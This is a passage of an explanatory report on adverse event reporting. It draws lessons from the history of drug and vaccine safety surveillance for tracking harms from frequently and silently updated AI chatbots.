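# Adverse event reporting for frequently updated AI models

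## What an adverse event report can show when the product keeps changing

An adverse event report describes a harm that followed the use of a product. Patients, doctors and companies send these reports to the manufacturer or to a public authority. Regulators of medicines, vaccines and medical devices use them to look for dangers that testing before sale did not reveal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices alone, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

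FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), a guidance document for drug companies, gives the reason to keep collecting reports after a product is on the market. Soon after launch, far more people may take a drug than took it in the trials, and they may do so in settings the trials did not cover. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a similar case for artificial intelligence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor. They argued that no safety policy prevents every serious harm, so learning what harms arise in practice becomes more important as AI models spread.

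The comparison with medicine is difficult because manufacturers seldom change a tablet, and production records usually show when they do. An AI provider can change a model on any day and keep the same name, so by the time anyone reads a report about a chatbot, the version it describes may no longer exist.

### Events, signals and two ways of looking for harm

The European Union's current definition of an adverse event for medicines is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026. (ICH is an international body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules.) An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has used a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A rash that appears two days after the first tablet is therefore an adverse event, even if a new washing powder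 caused it. An adverse reaction is an event for which a causal link to the medicine is at least a reasonable possibility. For reporting purposes, though, an event that someone reports unprompted counts as a reaction even if the reporter gives no view on the cause.

This loose test makes sense because a doctor who sees one patient with a rash can rarely work out the cause, but a regulator with reports of two hundred similar rashes might. For other products too, an "adverse event" in this broad sense is a harm that follows use, whether or not the product caused it. Writers on AI more often use the term "AI incident", which usually means that the system caused or contributed to the harm.

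EMA accepts a report on a medicine only if it includes an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A valid report does not need a lot number, which identifies the quantity of a product made in one production run. US manufacturing rules (eCFR) require that number to be traceable to the complete history of how the firm made, packed and distributed the lot. An investigator can use it to examine whether the harm is limited to one production run or extends to the product as a whole. A report without a lot number is much less useful for that question.

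Passive surveillance relies on people or firms to send in reports, while active surveillance means searching the records of a defined group of users for harms, whether or not anyone reported them. The practical difference, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* explains, is that active surveillance has a known denominator. Suppose a hospital network checks the files of all 50,000 patients who received a drug and finds 25 liver injuries. That is 1 in 2,000, which the network can compare with the rate in similar patients who never took the drug. Twenty-five letters from doctors about the same injury give no rate, because nobody knows how many patients the cases came from. Active surveillance costs more, however, and FDA warns that when it relies on a few chosen hospitals, the patients may be few and unrepresentative.

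Either method can produce a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm. The definition in EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) also includes new aspects of a known harm, such as a change in its frequency or severity. This matters for a product that changes, because if an update makes a known fault twice as common, the increase is itself a signal. FDA cautions that the absence of a signal does not mean that no problem exists.

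### How harms turn into reports

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive:

number of reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Exposure is how much people used the product, measured in doses, patients, miles or conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more abstractly as the opportunity for harm to occur. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The last term is the fraction of those harms that anyone reports. For drugs, most harms usually go unreported. The paper points out that a raw count of AI incidents combines all three terms.

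In a hypothetical case, a chatbot handles a million conversations a week. One in a thousand ends in harm to the user, and users report 4% of these harms, so the provider receives 40 reports a week. After the provider updates the chatbot, the number rises to 80.

| | Conversations per week | Harms per 1,000 conversations | Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
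| Before the update | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 4% | 2,000 | 80 |
| Harm per use doubles | 1,000,000 | 2 | 4% | 2,000 | 80 |
| Willingness to report doubles | 1,000,000 | 1 | 8% | 1,000 | 80 |

The last three rows explain the rise equally well but call for different responses. If harm per conversation doubled, the provider should probably withdraw the update. If use doubled, the update may not be at fault, although twice as many people are now being harmed. If users became more likely to report, perhaps because the new version has a more visible "report a problem" button, harm has not increased and the provider is learning about more of the harm that occurs.

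These changes can also happen together, and some combinations are badly misleading. If use grows fourfold while harm per conversation falls by half, the provider again receives 80 reports, even though the update made each conversation safer. If harm per conversation doubles while the share that users report drops from 4% to 2% because complaining has lost its novelty, the provider receives 40 reports, the same as before, and has no reason to investigate.

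An update also changes all three quantities at once. It attracts new users, changes what the system does, and draws press coverage that reminds people they can complain. FDA describes the same pattern for medical devices. The number of reports can change while the true rate of harm stays the same when new technology alters how much doctors use a device, when a firm changes its reporting process, or after publicity. For drugs, FDA says the number of reports also depends on the time since launch.

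Dividing this month's reports by last month's cancels any factor that stayed the same. An analyst can therefore follow the trend in harm without knowing whether users report 4% of harms or 0.4%, provided that the share held steady. This is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals. They estimate the trends in harm and exposure separately and then ask which grew faster. The approach looks sound to the extent that the reporting share is stable, which is least safe to assume in the weeks after a well-publicised update.

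The harm rate in the formula includes harms that would have happened anyway, because an adverse event need not have a causal link to the product. Epidemiologists call this part the background rate, which is how often a condition occurs in comparable people who did not take the drug. Some people who talk to a chatbot during a depressive episode would have come to harm without it, so a chatbot that becomes popular with depressed people will be the subject of more reports for that reason alone.

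The formula also assumes that each report represents one harm, which is often untrue. FDA acknowledges that its own files contain many duplicates and unverified claims. News-based collections of AI incidents can depart much further from one record per harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched one of them, the AI Incident Database, for conversations in which a US user sought support and an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests that elicited such replies, and three broader accounts, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users. They estimated that those twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore close to meaningless, because one entry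 can represent a single death or thousands of conversations.

Regulators acknowledge these limits. In March 2026 FDA began to merge its separate collections of reports into one database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) reproduces the warning that visitors must acknowledge before the public dashboard opens: the reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs, whether its rate has changed over time, or whether one product is worse than another. After an update, a chatbot provider wants to know the second of these, whether the rate has changed.

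### One name, several systems

With a drug, it is fairly clear what the product is. EMA generally treats a signal as belonging to the active substance, so the signal applies to every brand that contains it. An AI product's name, however, often covers several different systems.

When a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child, the message first goes through a filter, often a small model that providers train to recognise dangerous requests. A router then chooses which of several models will answer, and may send a question that looks easy to a cheaper one. The software puts a system prompt before the message, a set of standing instructions that the parent normally never sees. A retrieval component may add text from documents or web pages, and the model may be able to use other tools, such as a calculator. Serving software on the provider's machines then computes an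 answer using the weights, the billions of numbers set by training that people usually mean by "the model". Another filter may check the answer before it is sent. The parent only ever interacts with the deployed system, which is all of these parts together.

If the answer contains a dangerous dose, the cause could be new weights, a loosened filter, an out-of-date page found by the retrieval component, or a router that picked the weaker model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, including any compression of them to save computing. The system layer covers prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computing the provider allows per answer. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the same model, such as a provider's chat app and the programming interface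 (API) it sells to other companies. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current AI rules concentrate on the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date. An undisclosed change to a filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same. Researchers have found a fair amount of evidence that silent updates happen.

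Model names can also cause confusion. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a lasting name that the provider can point at one snapshot after another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Aliases let software developers get improvements without changing their code. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered aliases for this purpose and told customers in its *Models overview* that an alias would typically move to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release.

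A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. Identifiers for older Claude snapshots included a date. Those from the 4.6 generation onward don't, so they look like aliases, but Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the underlying model stays constant for as long as the identifier exists. The promise excludes the convenience aliases that still work for some earlier models. Most people who report a harm won't know this and will write down the name on the screen. A name like "GPT-5" refers to a product line that may include many snapshots.

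Even a fixed snapshot can answer the same prompt in different ways. The software builds a reply piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two replies can differ after a few words. A developer can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero, or by fixing the "seed" from which the random numbers start. Abraham and Bucknall point out that neither setting guarantees that the same snapshot is still in use.

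### What an investigator needs to know

Whoever decides what to do about the 80 reports first has to establish how many harms went unreported and whether those harms differ from the reported ones. People who never noticed that the advice was wrong, for example, will not report it.

Unless each report identifies the version that gave the answer, investigators can only guess from dates whether an event involved the updated model. That guess can be wrong because a provider that releases an update gradually may have two versions running in the same week, and reports often come in long after the event.

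A rise in weekly reports may be due to chance. If reports arrive independently of one another and average 40 a week, most weekly counts will fall between about 27 and 53. A rise to 46 could easily be chance, but 80 is far outside that range. However, reports do not always arrive independently, since one news story can prompt thirty people to write in on the same day.

A laboratory can test an unused vial from a suspect lot of vaccine. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to replay the event by running the same input on the same deployed system to see whether the reported output returns. Replay requires a record of the input and a system that the provider has not yet replaced.

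## 1950s to 2000s: voluntary reports of drug harms and how many go missing

National schemes for reporting drug harms began after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that its manufacturer also promoted for morning sickness, went on sale in dozens of countries between 1958 and 1960. In 1959 doctors in Germany reported the first babies with phocomelia, a malformation in which the arms or legs are very short or missing. The manufacturer strongly denied a link, and the drug stayed on the German market until 27 November 1961 and on the British market until 2 December. There were about 10,000 cases worldwide, including more than 500 in Britain, according to the Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004).

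Individual doctors raised the alarm about thalidomide. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that an Australian, Dr McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* in 1961 that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, against a usual rate of 1.5%. A German doctor, Dr Lenz, raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting. Britain had no official body that collected such observations. Kenneth Robinson, a member of parliament, complained in 1963 that a manufacturer "could market any product, however inadequately tested, however dangerous".

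The British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs that June. On 4 May 1964 its chairman, Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country asking them to promptly report any untoward condition that drug treatment might have caused. Doctors replied on prepaid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name, and within a year the committee was receiving up to 100 a week. Dunlop promised to keep the reports confidential, and the health ministers promised never to use them to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. Doctors didn't have to prove that the drug was to blame. These terms made reporting easy and safe, but they also led to many reports of harms that the drug had not caused.

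Other countries built similar schemes. The FDA holds drug reports going back to 1969, even though the United States had largely escaped thalidomide because an FDA reviewer, Dr Kelsey, doubted its safety in pregnancy. According to *WHODrug*, the World Health Organization started an international programme in 1968 with ten member countries, and it had 165 by 2019. Members send their reports to a shared database, VigiBase, where a reaction too rare to stand out in one country may be noticeable across several.

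### What a report contains and who sends it

FDA requires the same four elements as EMA: a patient, a reporter, a suspect product and an event. A company that has all four must prepare a report and include whatever else it knows (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). It must also decide whether the event was serious and whether the prescribing information already mentions it. Much of this information goes into standard fields that software can sort. The rest goes into a free-text narrative, which often contains the most valuable details.

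Suppose a patient develops jaundice after starting an antibiotic. A useful narrative would include the date of the first tablet, the date the skin turned yellow, the results of hepatitis tests, the patient's other medicines, and whether the liver recovered after the patient stopped the drug. A reviewer needs these details to compare the drug with other explanations. Ball and Dal Pan, both at FDA, write that this comparison still depends mainly on expert judgement.

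Reporters can often supply missing details later. Since 2000, British reporters have replaced the patient's name with an identifier that only they can match to a medical file. If the regulator has a question, the reporter can look up the file. This works because the patient's records still exist, but the record of a chatbot conversation may no longer exist.

Britain first asked only doctors and dentists to report, and later added coroners, pharmacists and nurses. In 1983 an official working party advised against accepting reports directly from patients. The Stationery Office's review recommended accepting them in 2004, because patients may notice features that otherwise go unreported, and patient reporting began in 2005, according to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. Reporting is voluntary for all of these groups but mandatory for drug companies.

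The American rules are similar. Clinicians and patients report voluntarily, while FDA requires manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive and healthcare facilities to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. According to Ball and Dal Pan, FDA receives nearly two million drug reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. The system is less compulsory than the large industry figure suggests, because a company can pass on only what it has learned, often from a doctor or patient who had no duty to tell it anything.

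### How many harms go missing

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count of the same harms. They might examine every patient on a set of hospital wards, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many reached the national scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 broadly similar studies from 12 countries. Across these studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

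If 94% of harms are missing, which is the median, 30 reports represent 500 harms. The same 30 reports represent about 170 harms if 82% are missing, and 1,500 if 98% are. Because this range is so wide, nobody can use a figure from the review to convert one drug's reports into a reliable number of injuries.

Some of the gap is deliberate. For established drugs, the Yellow Card Scheme has concentrated on serious reactions, so a mild headache after taking an old medicine may count as missing even though the regulator did not ask for a report. But many serious reactions also go unreported. In the general practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median share that went unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Among 19 studies that each looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median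 was 85%.

The results of individual studies vary just as widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national scheme. In a single Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients, but one hospital's reporting rate may differ greatly from the rate across a whole country.

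In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues estimated what share of cases were reported to VAERS, the US vaccine scheme. They divided the rate of reports per million doses by the rate of confirmed cases in the health records of about nine million people. The table shows some of their results for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction.

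| Vaccine | Cases per million doses in health records | Reports per million doses in VAERS | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% |
| Shingles (live vaccine) | 6.58 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Influenza, all types | 1.53 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Pandemic influenza, 2009 | 2.11 | 1.6 | 76% |

The shingles and pandemic vaccines produced the same number of reports per dose, although anaphylaxis was about three times as common after the shingles vaccine. Reports distorted the comparison between influenza vaccines even more. They made the pandemic vaccine look eight times as dangerous as influenza vaccines in general, but its anaphylaxis rate in the health records was only about 1.4 times as high.

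Miller and colleagues suggest that the high share in 2009 may reflect health authorities' efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic. The authorities printed details of VAERS on vaccination cards, worked with the neurologists' professional academy and appointed a vaccine safety coordinator in each state. The 76% estimate is uncertain because the rate in the health records corresponds to only three cases among 1.4 million doses. The true share could be much lower.

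A second comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. After the pandemic vaccine, VAERS captured an estimated 55% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among US servicemen aged 17 to 44, but 15% among civilian men of the same age. Both groups received the same vaccine, and the difference may come from a military policy on reporting. These figures rest on five and eight reports respectively, so the size of the gap is also uncertain.

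Earlier work found that VAERS received reports of 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, 47% of bowel obstructions after a rotavirus vaccine, and under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Severity probably explains much of that variation, but the 2009 results suggest that the share reported can also vary widely for a single condition.

### Why clinicians stay silent

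Richard Platt of Harvard Medical School described the steps of reporting in an account recorded by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies. A clinician has to recognise that a medical problem may be a drug reaction, remember where to find the form, and then spend substantial time filling it in. A harm can go unreported at any of these steps. Miller and colleagues think the first step partly explains why only 12% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after one seasonal influenza vaccine were reported. The neurologists who treat the syndrome rarely give vaccinations and may not know that the patient recently had one. Similarly, a hospital doctor could easily treat someone after bad medical advice from a chatbot without knowing that the patient had used one.

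Surveys of clinicians give a longer list of reasons. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and sorted the reasons using the "seven deadly sins" of under-reporting that Inman proposed in 1976. Ignorance, which includes not knowing what to report or how, appeared in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, appeared in 85%. Complacency, the belief that only safe drugs reach the market, appeared in 46%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 45%.

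These are shares of studies, and the shares of clinicians are much smaller. On average, 38% of respondents gave a reason that the review classed as ignorance, and 33% gave one that it classed as lethargy. Survey response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the studies described the non-respondents, who may well be the same clinicians who don't file reports.

Dunlop told doctors in 1964 that suspicion was enough to justify a report, but in a third of the studies clinicians still held back reports because they could not be certain that the drug was responsible. Designers of a new reporting scheme for AI harms should expect the same reluctance, since users can seldom show that a chatbot's answer caused what followed.

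### What raises the number of reports

The best evidence on remedies for under-reporting is a Cochrane review by Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*. It covers 15 studies with about 62,000 participants, all in high-income countries. Five randomised trials in Portugal and Spain tested a training session with a reminder card and a report form. Over the next 13 to 16 months, trained doctors and pharmacists sent three times as many reports as those who didn't receive the training (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). The review illustrates this with a rise from 80 to 240 reports per 1,000 practitioners a year, or from about one report per practitioner every twelve years to one every four.

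Making the form easier to reach may also help. In one trial, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form doubled the number of reports. Reports rose by a combined 95% in two other studies, one of a link in electronic patient records and one of forms in bulletins and prescription pads. Neither study had a control group, and Shalviri and colleagues rate that evidence as very uncertain. Letters and emails had no clear effect.

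The largest increase came from a hospital where a pharmacist joined ward rounds, read charts and interviewed patients. Staff recorded eleven times as many drug harms on wards with the pharmacist as on wards without. The study was small and not randomised, but a large effect is plausible because the pharmacist was looking for harms instead of waiting for someone to report them.

Legal duties to report have a poorer record. The Stationery Office's review rejected compulsory reporting by clinicians on the grounds that it had not raised reporting rates in other countries. Shalviri and colleagues found only one study of government rules. It tested them in combination with payments and fines, and its result was compatible with anything from a halving of reporting to an almost fourfold increase.

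None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so the trials cannot show how much of the increase was useful. Evidence from Britain is somewhat reassuring. Regional centres that trained local clinicians raised the number of Yellow Cards, and the proportion of reports about serious reactions or new drugs was at least as high in those centres' regions as elsewhere.

Even a threefold rise from 6% would bring the share of harms reported to only 18%. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the effect of training fades. If a regulator trains doctors one year and then stops, reports about a drug may triple and then fall back even though the drug's safety hasn't changed.

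### What 6% of the harms can reveal

Nobody can calculate rates of harm from Yellow Cards, according to the Stationery Office's review. The common argument that a system missing 94% of harms must be useless is therefore correct about rates.

Discovering an unknown harm takes much less information. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in 50 people, and each case independently has a 6% chance of producing a report. The chance that the regulator receives no reports is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. On average, it will receive three. If liver failure is otherwise very rare in young, healthy patients, three reports may be enough to start an investigation.

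The review lists fourteen major safety problems that the scheme helped to identify between 1995 and 2003. They include kidney failure from *Aristolochia*, a plant in some Chinese herbal remedies, and heart problems with the stomach drug cisapride. Britain banned *Aristolochia* in 1999 and suspended the use of cisapride in 2000. Sudden cardiac deaths led to the withdrawal of sertindole in 1998, though the drug returned in 2002 with stronger warnings. These cases show that voluntary reports can help identify harms, but the review has no matching list of harms that the scheme missed or found late, so the share it caught can't be estimated from these cases.

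Voluntary reporting is weakest for harms that are already common. If a drug raises older patients' yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 to 12 in 1,000, a doctor who sees one more heart attack has little reason to suspect the drug. A chatbot that makes many users slightly worse at managing their diabetes would be similarly hard to detect from complaints. A chatbot that tells someone to take a lethal dose is much more likely to be reported.

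### When the reporting share moves

As with the chatbot whose weekly reports doubled, a rise in reports about a drug shows a rise in harm only if the share of harms that get reported stayed the same. If publicity raises that share from 6% to 12%, 500 harms produce 60 reports instead of 30, and an analyst who still assumes 6% will estimate 1,000 harms.

British reports show several jumps of this kind. Reports rose in the mid-1970s after the withdrawal of practolol, a heart drug that had damaged patients' eyes and skin. The regulator launched a drug safety bulletin and put a yellow reminder page in prescription pads at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the scandal contributed. Reports rose again in 1986, when the pads began to include the reporting card itself, and in 2000, when a meningitis vaccination campaign exposed more people to the vaccine and probably drew more attention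 to side effects. In Ghana, reports per million people rose from 13 in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Actual harm is unlikely to have risen nearly tenfold in six years.

Newness has a similar effect, partly by design. Britain has marked new drugs with a black triangle since 1976, and it asks for reports of every suspected reaction to them. Once a drug loses its triangle, the regulator asks only for reports of serious reactions, so reports may fall even if patients suffer as many reactions as before. Training may widen the difference. In two of the trials that Shalviri and colleagues reviewed, it multiplied reports about new drugs by almost nine. Updates can make a chatbot new to its users several times a year, while a drug is new only once, or perhaps again when its maker changes the formula, as a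 surge of reports about thyroid pills later showed.

Lawsuits can raise or lower the share of harms that people report. Advertisements for claimants may prompt people to report injuries from years earlier. But clinicians gave legal worries as a reason for not reporting in 29% of the studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed.

The date of each harm can help an analyst separate the effect of publicity from a real increase in harm. If news coverage in June produces a wave of reports and many of them describe injuries from the previous winter, people are probably reporting old harms they would not otherwise have reported. If nearly all the injuries date from after a change to the product in May, the change is a more likely cause, though people also remember recent events more easily.

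## 1955 to 2017: tracing harm to a lot or a changed formula

Investigators can trace a cluster of injuries that starts in May to a change in the product only if they can find out what changed and who received the new version. Medicines do change while keeping the same name. A production run can go wrong, a company can replace an ingredient or move production to another factory, and a supplier can substitute a cheaper material. In the four cases below, investigators used quite different records to find the change, and in two the cause is still open to dispute.

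### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

In April 1955 the US government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained poliovirus inactivated with formaldehyde. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the agency heard on 25 April of a child in Chicago who became paralysed about a week after an injection of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories. Five more reports arrived from California the next day. On 27 April the government asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine, which it did immediately.

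Six cases were enough because they formed a pattern. Some of the children lived in places with no other known polio, they fell ill at similar intervals after the injection, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. As more cases came in, among children with complete records, paralysis had begun in the injected limb in 43 of 55 who received Cutter's vaccine, compared with 1 of 10 who received vaccine from another company, Lilly. The agency also knew roughly how many people had received each company's vaccine. Within a month of injection, 17 per 100,000 Cutter recipients had polio, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers combined.

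Some of Cutter's polio vaccine was more dangerous than the rest. The company made it in bulk under numbered production orders, then divided each order into smaller filling lots for distribution. Nathanson and Hall (1955) matched cases to those production orders in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*. Their count includes relatives and neighbours who probably caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

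| Production order | Doses given | Polio cases | Cases per 100,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19460 | 34,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 19463 | 63,000 | 9 | 14 |
| 19467 | 61,000 | 9 | 15 |
| 19468 | 73,000 | 98 | 134 |
| 19762 | 56,000 | 6 | 11 |
| 19764 | 51,000 | 40 | 78 |
| 19766 | 64,000 | 6 | 9 |
| 19767 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

Nathanson and Hall could assign 168 cases to an order. They assigned 138 of those to orders 19468 and 19764, which made up less than a third of the doses. They could not assign another 36 cases because the data were incomplete.

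Idaho's clinics had used two filling lots, and for nearly 60 cases nobody could tell which was involved. This barely affected the analysis because both lots came from the same production order, 19468. Vaccine that reached patients through commercial channels was harder to analyse. In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall counted 70 cases from lots distributed this way but did not know exactly how many people had received vaccine from them.

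Laboratories could also test the vaccine itself. Time magazine reported that the Public Health Service eventually found live virus in all six suspected batches. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different count of seven out of eight lots. It puts the final toll at 164 people with severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

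Tests were less helpful with one lot from another manufacturer, Wyeth. Vaccinated children in Maryland developed polio, as did some of their relatives and neighbours, in circumstances that Langmuir and colleagues found hard to explain as coincidence. Several laboratories tested the lot extensively in cell cultures and monkeys and found no poliovirus. That doesn't rule out live virus in the lot, since it may have been in only a few vials or in amounts too small to detect. Dhawan and colleagues attribute 37 cases to Wyeth's vaccine.

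The investigation also found that the records companies sent to the government before sale covered only the lots they wanted to release and omitted those they had discarded. Manufacturers had fairly often found live virus in vaccine after the formaldehyde should have inactivated it, but the regulator could not tell from these records that the process was unreliable. After the recall, federal epidemiologists listed every polio case in a vaccinated child by lot number, so that two cases from one lot would stand out even if they occurred in different states.

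### Eprex, 1998

Eprex is Johnson & Johnson's brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many patients with kidney disease take it for anaemia. Until 1998 the company stabilised the drug with albumin, a protein from human blood. It then replaced the albumin with a detergent, polysorbate 80, in most countries outside the United States, because albumin carried a theoretical risk of infection. The active ingredient and the name stayed the same.

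Some patients later formed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own natural hormone. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and many needed transfusions. In the decade after epoetin drugs came into use in 1989, doctors linked three such cases to them. Between 1998 and 2000, doctors in France alone reported 13, 12 of them in patients on Eprex. Seidl, Hainzl and colleagues (2011), in *Tungsten-Induced Denaturation and Aggregation of Epoetin Alfa During Primary Packaging*, put the total at 112 by September 2002. That December, more than four years after the change, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients.

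The condition was so rare that few doctors could have noticed a pattern. Boven, Stryker and colleagues calculated in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (2005) that the most affected form of the drug caused 4.6 cases per 10,000 patient-years in 2001 to 2003, where a patient-year is one patient treated for one year. At that rate, a clinic with 100 patients would see a case about once every twenty years.

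Boven and colleagues, several of whom worked for Johnson & Johnson, blamed the combination of the new detergent, polysorbate 80, and the uncoated rubber stoppers used in Eprex syringes since 1994. The company's chemists found that polysorbate 80 drew compounds out of the rubber, and in mice those compounds strengthened the immune response to another protein. They found none of these compounds in syringes with coated stoppers. Patients who used the coated syringes had 0.26 cases per 10,000 patient-years, and the rate with uncoated ones was 17 times as high. That comparison is weak on its own because the coated group had only one case and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 3 to 707. Patients who received the detergent formula from vials, without the syringe stopper, also had a very low rate, which supports the theory.

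To make these comparisons, Boven and colleagues needed to know which form of Eprex each patient had used, but the brand name covered all of them. For 46 of the 182 cases they assigned to uncoated syringes, they assumed the patient had used a syringe rather than a vial, based on what was on sale in that country at the time. They could not classify another 12 cases. The tracing therefore depended less on lot numbers than on a list of when each form went on sale in each country.

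Other researchers suspected that the drug itself was less stable at high temperatures without albumin, according to a case report, *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)*. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, found that the rate among kidney patients fell by 83% after hospitals and patients adopted stricter rules for storing, handling and administering Eprex. This seems to support the idea that the drug was unstable, but Boven and colleagues found that heat also increased leaching from the stoppers. Better refrigeration would therefore have reduced cases under either explanation.

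Seidl and colleagues, many of whom worked for Sandoz, the maker of a competing epoetin, doubted that the leached compounds alone could make the immune system attack a natural hormone. In the subtitle of *Erhythropoetin-associated PRCA*, Schellekens and Jiskoot (2006) called the episode "still an unresolved mystery".

A later registry did not settle the matter. Macdougall, Casadevall and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of erythropoietin antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia*, followed more than 15,000 patients, including 5,948 who used Eprex from the new coated syringes. They found three cases in the Eprex group, or 3.6 per 10,000 patient-years, not far below the peak rate for the uncoated syringes. This is weak evidence that the coating achieved little, because three cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7 to 10.5, and because the registry's doctors checked every patient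 whose treatment stopped working, while Boven and colleagues relied on voluntary reports. Patients on two rival products had 1.4 cases per 10,000 patient-years, a difference from Eprex that could easily be due to chance.

### Contaminated heparin, 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from the intestines of pigs and cattle. From late 2007, some American patients had sudden reactions to it that resembled severe allergy, including swollen faces and falling blood pressure. Health authorities received several alerts about patients on dialysis, according to *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*, and recalls followed, first in the United States and then in Europe. The pattern was likely to emerge in dialysis clinics because staff there give heparin to the same patients repeatedly and watch them as they receive it.

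By June 2008 chemists had identified the main contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a substance that does not occur in nature. Someone had probably added it on purpose. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later analysis of raw and finished heparin, concluded that the adulteration took place in the first steps of production. This finding depended on surviving samples of the raw material, because the finished product alone could not have shown it.

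The contaminated heparin had passed its quality tests. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the standard test measured how well a sample prevented clotting, on the assumption that impurities would weaken this effect. The contaminant did not weaken it enough for the test to detect. Chemists found the contaminant with other methods, including nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about a molecule's structure.

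Nobody knows exactly how many people the contaminated heparin harmed. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Heparin Mimetics* cites 246 deaths among heparin patients in the period, though the contaminant may not have caused all of them. According to *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*, patients probably received millions of contaminated doses, but authorities received only hundreds of reports. Under-reporting can explain some of that gap, but most patients probably had no reaction.

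Doctors at one Brazilian hospital found the contaminant in heparin they were using, though none of their patients had reacted. In laboratory tests, the contaminant in those samples did not trigger the chemical process behind the fall in blood pressure, perhaps because it had partly broken down in transport or storage. So a lot with no reports may still be contaminated.

### Thyroid tablets, 2007

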